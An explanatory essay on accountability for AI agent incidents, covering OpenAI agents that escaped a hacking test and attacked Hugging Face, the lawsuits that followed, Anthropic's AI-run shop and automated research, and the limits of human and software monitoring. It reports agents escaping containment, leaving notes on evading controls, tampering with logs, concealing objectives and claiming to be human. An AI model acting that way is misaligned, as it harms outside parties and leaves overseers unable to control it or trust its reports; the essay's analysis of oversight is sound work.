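In its summary, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it "should never have occurred". The summary and the technical report, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on the missed signals. The report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says "should have". The summary's wording comes closer to admitting fault, although both documents add that this is clear with hindsight.

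Under OpenAI's new rules on stopping tests, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must be told about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

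These expensive steps address the failures that OpenAI describes, but they do not establish who was responsible for the earlier decisions. The two publications identify the people involved only by role, such as "on-call response staff".

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their investigation therefore mostly left out the decisions of May and June, and the public record of those decisions rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

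OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Even if that is true, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to outside investigators. Duball also reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

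### Questions for Altman

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million and to release the full record of the agents' actions so that researchers could study it (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). The company did not go to court. Public officials and a legal charity have made most of the effort to hold someone to account.

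In early August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order covers any notes the agent left for "future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls. The warning was addressed to Altman by name, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026), but the records belong to the company, and a demand to preserve them is not an accusation against him. The fifteen do not appear to have filed a joint lawsuit. Alabama's attorney general separately subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to headlines collected in *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (PULSE, 2026).

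Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has come closest to questioning an individual. He chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, and in September he sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. According to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", mainly because the company did not do more once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour. He also complained that OpenAI had removed important details from its report.

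Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that one of Hawley's 16 questions was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" A Senate investigation can embarrass an executive and make him explain himself, but it cannot fine or dismiss him. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the company had already investigated the incident extensively and published a detailed report. Neither Hawley nor Altman appears to have published any answers to the questions.

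### The lawsuits

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The defendants are the company and the Foundation (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit is not a class action, and no class action over the incident appears to have followed.

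LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. It also cites the state's new ban on the autonomy defence to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but that ban does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. The lawsuit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The alert of 27 June supports this argument, but the responders are only known to have seen activity inside OpenAI's own network that day, two weeks before the break-in.

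OpenAI can also point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The ban on the autonomy defence applies when an AI system has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so the group may first have to persuade the court that it is entitled to sue.

California does not have this difficulty, because its attorney general sues on behalf of the public. Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, his office had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October, and he sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that he alleges its agents escaped more than 80 times. The case is only weeks old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on anything important.

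In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and blames human decisions made before the agents acted. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His argument fits the record fairly well, though OpenAI can reply that the agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software.

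The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have realised that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's publications say that its security team found the suspicious activity first, on 19 July, and then worked out the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide which account is correct, since this bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked.

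The complaint names the Foundation, the company and "Does 1–100", but no executive or director. "Doe" defendants are placeholders that let a plaintiff in California add people or companies later. Bonta could add an executive if the evidence pointed to one, but plaintiffs routinely include such placeholders, so little can be inferred about his plans from them.

California seeks up to $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). California courts decide case by case what counts as one violation. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe up to $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the July incident, the maximum would be $1.75 million, still trivial for OpenAI. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled users of its services, and a million violations of that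 kind could come to $2.5 billion. Any share the Foundation paid would come from a charity's money.

The injunction Bonta wants could matter more for individuals. If a court ordered OpenAI not to run such tests without certain safeguards, an executive who knew about the order and deliberately broke it could be held in contempt of court. Personal liability would depend on what the executive did after a clear instruction, as it would with an emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

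### Delaware's special position

Delaware's Department of Justice has also subpoenaed OpenAI, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November. The subpoena is addressed to the company and demands evidence, but does not accuse it of wrongdoing. It has not led to a public lawsuit so far.

Delaware may nevertheless be the best place to examine the board itself. Both the company and the Foundation are incorporated there, and the state's attorney general helped set the conditions of the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation is a charity, so it has no shareholders who could sue its directors on its behalf. The attorney general is largely responsible for enforcing those directors' duties. She could ask whether the Foundation gave the committee enough staff, as the agreement requires, and what the committee asked the company to report.

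The company's shareholders could separately sue its directors. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, they would have to show bad faith, and nothing published so far shows that a warning reached any non-executive director before the break-in. Altman and any other executive on the board may have known more, but according to the employees' own account, Altman was not closely involved in security decisions.

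Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, wants a stricter standard. He argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. This overstates the law, because directors may in good faith keep the managers and repair the system. His argument would be stronger if the board had never looked into what the executives did with the employees' emails, but whether it has is not public.

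Federal and European regulators are also asking questions. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. These demands are aimed at the companies too. Only Hawley has asked a named person to explain his decisions, and none of the inquiries is known to seek damages, a ban or punishment for an individual.

### Could the committee have known?

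The first public sign that the Safety and Security Committee knew about the agents' behaviour is a statement of 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. The technical report describes the committee reviewing the investigation and the repairs, but does not mention anyone telling the committee about the observations in May, the alert in June or the intrusion found on 5 July. OpenAI has not published the committee's minutes, so an earlier briefing is possible, but a company under this much pressure would have had good reason to mention one.

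If the committee was not told, unclear rules are a likelier reason than concealment. OpenAI plans to write rules on which kinds of behaviour employees must escalate, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear. A responder who thought an alert was harmless had no reason to tell a manager, let alone a director. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, in which safety leaders from across the company make recommendations to executives. There is no public evidence that this group heard about the June alert either.

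The board could also have heard from the two employees who emailed executives in April. If they had instead used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, and their report had counted as one about catastrophic risk, the directors should have received it with that quarter's reports by the end of June, about two weeks before the break-in. It is not known whether anyone forwarded the emails to the board.

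The committee could also have requested a list of every case in which an agent reached something it was not supposed to. Its members knew that OpenAI tested powerful models with safeguards switched off to measure dangerous abilities. They needed no expertise in hacking to make this request, only an interest in tests as well as releases. If they had made it, the team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May would have had somewhere to report it.

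The committee's job requires time and staff. In November 2025, the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could do it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The audit also claims that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, right before the incident. If so, the committee had lost a group of employees who might have brought it bad news.

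### Could it have stopped the test?

The committee's best-known power, halting the release of a model, would not have helped in July. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The other model involved was already on sale, and the tests used a special version of it.

The committee's broader powers might have been enough to restrict the test. It oversees development as well as deployment and can require safeguards, which might include an order such as "no hacking tests until someone is monitoring the agents' reasoning". But the agreement's clearest example of a safeguard is halting a release, and an executive could have argued that running an internal test was management's decision. The committee's authority on this question appears to be untested. In practice, an executive would be unlikely to defy a committee whose fellow directors can replace the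 company's board, although the events of November 2023 showed the limits of that threat.

Speed was the larger obstacle. A committee could have met in the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the start of the break-in. The intrusion of early July left much less time, because responders discovered it on the Sunday of a holiday weekend and the tests resumed on Tuesday. No board committee can supervise agents at that pace, and directors can't reasonably be expected to be on call at night.

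The restart was different, because the tests had already stopped and keeping them off for another week would have done no harm. OpenAI could have made the restart a reserved decision, so that after agents took over one of its own systems, only the committee, or a named executive who had to report to it, could approve new hacking tests. This would have delayed the researchers, but it would also have made somebody ask why the agents had attacked the service.

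Even if asked to approve the restart, the committee might well have said yes. It would have heard from the leaders in charge of the response, who believed they had found and fixed the problem and did not know about the message board. To decide differently, the directors would have needed to hear directly from the responders of 27 June or from the team that had noticed the agents in May. A right to approve the restart would have helped only if the person asking for approval had to collect every earlier report about the same agents.

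OpenAI's published plan comes close to this in one respect, because it promises to define who may approve "restoration" after an incident, as well as who may pause a run or isolate a system. But it does not assign any of these decisions to the committee, or specify which incidents the committee must hear about and how soon. The directors now know that agents can escape from a test and attack another company, so if it happens again, they will find it much harder to argue that they had no reason to ask.

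## Anthropic: overseeing AI that leads research and runs a business

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test meant to contain them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also given agents work that includes choosing the plan. Claude has run a small shop in Anthropic's office, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. In both jobs, Claude came close to the highest degree of self-direction.

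### A shop with an AI chief executive

The shop began as an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). With Andon Labs, an AI safety company, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, keep notes on its cash and write to wholesalers. It could also request physical help from Andon's employees, who restocked the shelves.

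The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a longer trial with two newer models. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. A second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, now acted as chief executive and set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week.

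The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. The sums were small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. The mistake was harmless, but a human executive relying on the message would have had to redo the subtraction to notice it.

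Cash contributed less than these results suggest. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each refund or credit cost the shop the whole sale, whereas a discount cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite Cash, its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius.

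Neither agent noticed when a plan was illegal. An engineer proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down only after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

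In the terms of Delaware law, selling tungsten cubes too cheaply is a business risk, while the onion contract and the wage offer are legal risks. A sales or profit target does not help an agent tell the two apart.

Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment interface, so Claudius had to ask a person before it bought anything. It could not get past this limit by misreading its instructions, because it lacked a tool to make payments. Anthropic does not report how many purchases people refused, and the approvals may have become routine. The limit also covered only buying, so the shop could still lose money by selling too cheaply.

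Required procedures also helped. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

The models are now old, and Anthropic's employees were trying to trick them for fun. A current model might well recognise an onion futures contract. But a company that uses the same model to do the work and to supervise it would still have weaker oversight than its organisation chart suggests.

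### How Anthropic measured "led"

Anthropic published the 26% figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) explains the concern behind the figure in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, and AI could move from collaborating with people to making consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

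IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was.

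The ratings use the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" roughly matches the level just below full autonomy, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. For example, a researcher might ask why a training run keeps failing, and Claude would choose the experiments, run them and report a cause. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of it, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

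The main weakness of the estimate is that Claude both investigated and rated Claude's work. The jump from February is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but 26% is less precise than it looks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes more broadly that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

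Claude is also getting better at making choices that a supervisor might want to overrule. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A head of research who overrules Claude at such points can no longer assume that her own choice would be better. She may still have good reason to overrule a step that is dangerous, even if it is good research.

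Anthropic relies heavily on software to watch the agents. IT之家 reports that one system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so most serious go to people. An executive could read all 50 in an afternoon, but would rely on the software to have picked the right ones.

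### Who answers for it

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must weigh profit, its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Outsiders cannot enforce this duty because the Delaware Code reserves such suits for shareholders, who need a stake of about $2 million at a listed company of this size. If a Claude agent damaged a business's servers, the business could sue Anthropic for the damage, but it could not sue the directors for failing to weigh its interests.

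The board has ultimate responsibility, as at any Delaware corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. It can therefore hold directors accountable for bad supervision by replacing them, but only if the trustees learn about the problem.

The seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

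Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, so she leads the body that supervises both her brother and herself. Anthropic separates the roles of chair and chief executive, as Boeing did after its crashes, but the separation provides little independence here, so the directors the trust elects matter more.

Anthropic's main document for oversight below the board is its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including doing AI research autonomously, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The October 2024 version put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of making the policy work. That officer approved decisions to train or release models based on safety assessments, received employees' reports of breaches, and had to tell the board about the most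 serious ones. Anthropic has revised the policy since then, so the officer's current powers may differ.

In 2024 the post belonged to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. By contrast, in the model offered by the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed the following year, the executive who monitors a risk does not run the research that creates it. A senior scientist understands the evidence better than an outsider would, but he may be judging work he wants to continue.

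It can be difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In August Anthropic reported on the risks of automated research. METR checked the reasoning in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about this, it matters who decides and whether that person has to explain the decision to the board.

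### What investors and directors have been told

Anthropic's prospectus devotes more than 90 pages to risks. The company warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" and that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Ortutay, 2026).

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline". An executive at Anthropic could therefore receive a reassuring safety report that rests partly on work by the kind of system it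 assesses. The company adds that the insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

Such warnings protect the company against investors who later claim that it did not disclose the risk. They would do little to prove bad faith in Delaware, because a general statement that agents might cause harm is too vague to be a red flag under the conditions in the Boeing ruling. But they would make it hard for a director to argue that control over agents was a minor matter that the board could reasonably overlook.

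The directors also have more specific information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. It concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. If a similar break-in happened after the directors had read this assessment, shareholders could cite it as a concrete warning, but they would still have to show that the directors had knowingly failed to act on it.

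### An attention budget

If the directors respond by telling the head of research to supervise her agents closely, the number of decisions to review will limit what she can do. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Assume that each agent in a run of that size makes one notable decision an hour, such as dropping an approach or asking for access to another machine, and that a person needs five minutes to review each decision.

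10,000 agents × 88 hours × 1 decision an hour = 880,000 decisions

880,000 decisions × 5 minutes ≈ 73,000 hours of review

10 hours of an executive's time ÷ 5 minutes = 120 decisions, or about 0.014%

Reviewing everything would take about 35 people working full time for a year. The assumptions are rough, but even if only a tenth of the decisions were worth reading and each took one minute, the executive could read only 600 of 88,000, which is still under 1%.

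She could choose her 120 decisions at random. If a share *p* of all decisions is bad, the chance that her sample contains at least one bad decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^120. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as *p* gets smaller.

| Bad decisions among 880,000 | Share of all decisions | Chance that she sees at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | 1% | 70% |
| 880 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 88 | 0.01% | 1.2% |
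| 1 | About 0.0001% | 0.014% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a common bad habit, such as agents skipping a required check, but it is almost useless for finding a single break-in. Even if all 120 sampled decisions look fine, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.5% of all decisions are bad, which could still be some 22,000.

Software can make the sample more useful by picking out suspicious decisions. If it blocked decisions at the rate Anthropic reported for August, it would block about 18 of the 880,000, and she could read them all in an hour and a half. But she wouldn't learn from those what the software had missed, so she should spend much of the remaining time on decisions it had allowed, and have somebody plant a few bad ones to see whether it catches them.

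### Decisions made before the run

The head of research has more influence before the agents start, because a goal or limit she sets at that point applies to all 880,000 decisions, and she can spend an hour on it. But agents may satisfy the wording of a limit and defeat its purpose, as at the shop, where discounts fell while refunds rose. Limits are safer when they do not rely on an agent's understanding. An agent without network access cannot email a supplier, however it interprets an instruction not to. Removing access also prevents some useful research that needs the internet.

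She can also draw up a list of decisions reserved for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests what the list might contain. It describes people at the company setting research priorities, judging which ideas to pursue, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but does not specify who makes each decision. To be useful to a board, the list would need names or job titles and a rule against delegating these decisions to an agent.

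For the 88-hour run, the list might cover giving agents internet access, switching off monitoring and restarting after a serious alert. In ten hours, she could spend half an hour on each of 20 such decisions. But if the list was so broad that agents referred 1% of their decisions to her, she would get 8,800 requests, which would take 733 hours to review, and she would soon be approving them unread.

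Agents also have to recognise a reserved decision when they reach one. Claudius started bargaining over a security officer's wages before anyone reminded it that it could not hire people. A determined agent might split one large decision into several small ones, as the drug wholesaler's agents did with orders in the earlier example. A system that blocks the action until a person unlocks it is safer, but this is easier to do for a payment than for a choice of research direction.

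Even a well-enforced decision may be a formality if the agents who prepare the case for it leave out, for example, that two runs tampered with their own logs. As with the restart of OpenAI's tests, approval is worth little unless the head of research also hears from people or systems not involved in the work.

People may also hand over important decisions voluntarily. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on about 250,000 conversations with Claude's chatbot and programming agent. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks. These were users rather than executives, and a consequential task does not always involve a consequential decision. But the finding challenges the assumption that people keep important work for themselves.

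### Stopping the agents and hearing from outsiders

During the run, the agents make 10,000 notable decisions an hour. If the head of research is the only person who can stop them and she sleeps for eight hours, they make 80,000 before she wakes up. The power to stop a run therefore has to belong to employees on duty, or to software that acts automatically. She must make sure that they have this power and that employees are not penalized for using it.

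A stop works only after someone notices a problem, and it cannot undo what the agents have already done. It may also miss a copy that is running somewhere the company does not know about. Halting for a false alarm on the third day could waste thousands of hours of computing. Under a rule like OpenAI's new one, which makes pausing the default after a severe alert, researchers will press for exceptions if most alerts turn out to be harmless.

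The head of research may also be tempted to play down a problem, especially if she chose the goal. Independent reports can reach the board without passing through her. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

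METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of such access. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and let it publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

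Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from the company's own directors. They could ask for the full version and hear from METR without managers in the room. It would be harder for them to judge what the evidence means. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it.

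### When agents leave safety to each other

Since people can see so few of the decisions, it would help if agents caught each other's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team of agents can be less careful than one agent working alone. They compared a single agent with a team built on the same model, for each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27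 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

The team had a project manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs missed about 16 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the weaker two.

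More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on different work.

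The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Each coder did its own part, which is normally what a developer wants. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. These differences explained much less of the gap in the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

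The researchers tested several remedies that a human manager might try. They had agents review each other's code, gave them a group chat, told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and told coders to report safety concerns to the project manager. The chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task, but none of these measures consistently closed the gap.

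Naming a safety lead worked better. The project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any coder's files. In the statistical analysis, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven across models. In the most reliable arrangement, the project manager also wrote down safety requirements before dividing up the work, and the gain was 32 points.

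The lead had the duty to look at the whole system and the power to repair it. The instruction to report concerns upwards separated that duty from that power, because a coder who saw a problem had to wait for the manager to act. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where agents wrote consulting proposals. With one older model, proposals were more ethical with an ethics lead outside the ordinary chain of command than with a single agent, as scored by another Claude model.

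These results come only from Claude models on artificial tasks in small teams. Both software tasks also involved a trade-off, so part of the improvement came from spending more or accepting fewer page views. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but a hospital's managers might prefer a different choice. That choice is a good candidate for a reserved decision because it concerns how much to spend to save a life.

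An AI safety lead also cannot answer for a failure in any of the usual senses, except by explaining what it did. Somebody has to choose it, define its powers and check its work. If the 10,000 agents in the 88-hour run worked in teams of nine, there would be about 1,100 safety leads. Reading one short report from each, at five minutes a report, would take more than 90 hours. The head of research would need employees to read most of the reports, and a rule for which problems must reach her while the agents are still running.

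## Where personal accountability should stop

An executive who can review less than 1% of her AI agents' decisions will eventually have to answer questions about a decision she never saw. The law could punish her for that decision, excuse her, or pursue only the company. A hypothetical incident shows how much this choice matters.

A food distributor incorporated in Delaware lets an AI agent run the cooling in its warehouses and tells it to cut the electricity bill. The agent lets temperatures rise at night and resets the alarms before anyone sees them. A warehouse manager finds warm chicken and emails the head of operations, who assumes a sensor is broken and tells nobody. The chief executive and the board approved the agent, but they never hear about the email, and their monthly safety reports look normal. Six weeks later, sixty people are in hospital, supermarkets are destroying stock,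 and outsiders have lost $200 million.

The victims could probably sue the distributor for negligence, since one of its own managers had noticed the fault. The table shows who would answer under five rules. The British rule covers only financial firms and the frontier AI laws cover only developers, so those two rows show who would answer if similar rules applied to food distributors.

| Rule | Who answers | Why |
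|---|---|---|
| Bad faith (Delaware) | Probably no individual | The directors had a reporting system and saw no warning; the head of operations was only careless |
| Reasonable steps (British finance) | The head of operations, and perhaps the chief executive | She ignored a written warning; he may have approved the agent without adequate safeguards |
| Company-only penalties (frontier AI laws) | The company | The law sets no penalty for its executives |
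| Strict liability of the company | The company, however careful it was | Victims need not prove what anyone knew |
| Responsible corporate officer (American food and drug law) | The head of operations, possibly the chief executive, and perhaps the warehouse manager | Each may have had the power to prevent or correct the problem |

Strict liability may fall on a different company from the one that used the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a producer is strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system learns after release. If the producer withholds technical evidence despite a court order to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. A shopper in Europe who fell ill could therefore claim against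 the agent's developer without proving carelessness.

### Convicting an executive who did not know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes furthest, because under it an executive can be convicted of a crime she knew nothing about. It began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled, but there was no evidence that he knew. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich.

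The Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that buyers cannot check drugs for themselves, so the law may place the risk on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". It added that if only companies were punished, some might treat the fines as a licence fee for illegal business. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal. He thought a manager might be liable to his company and its shareholders for negligence, but could not be a criminal unless Congress had clearly said so.

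In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse too, and some were still there in March 1972. When Park had asked about the problem, the company's head of legal affairs told him that a vice-president was handling it. Park testified that he could not have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

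The Court upheld this conviction too, by six votes to three. Prosecutors must show that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. The duty requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but not the impossible. An officer can therefore argue that he was powerless. If he produces evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

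The doctrine is harsher than a negligence rule, but a job title alone is not enough to convict someone. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, though he agreed with much of the majority's reasoning, which he read as a negligence standard. He objected that the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible.

At the food distributor, the head of operations would be easy to convict because she controlled the warehouses and had a written warning. The chief executive has a better defence than Park, who had learned from a 1970 letter that he could not rely on his subordinates to keep warehouses clean. But the Court noted that even if Park could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might have prevented basic hygiene failures in 16 warehouses. Similarly, the chief executive could not check every temperature the agent chose, but he could have insisted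 on alarms that the agent could not reset, and a jury might convict him for failing to do so.

Outside directors would probably be safe, because they had no direct authority over the cooling. The warehouse manager might not be, because if she could have switched the cooling to manual, prosecutors could argue that she had the power to correct the problem but only sent an email.

Park was fined only $250 in total, but a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each after a salmonella outbreak. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the Department of Justice to use the doctrine in cases involving AI, but the doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and a few other areas of public welfare. If the distributor's agent had broken into a rival's computers instead, prosecutors would generally have had to prove that a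 person acted knowingly.

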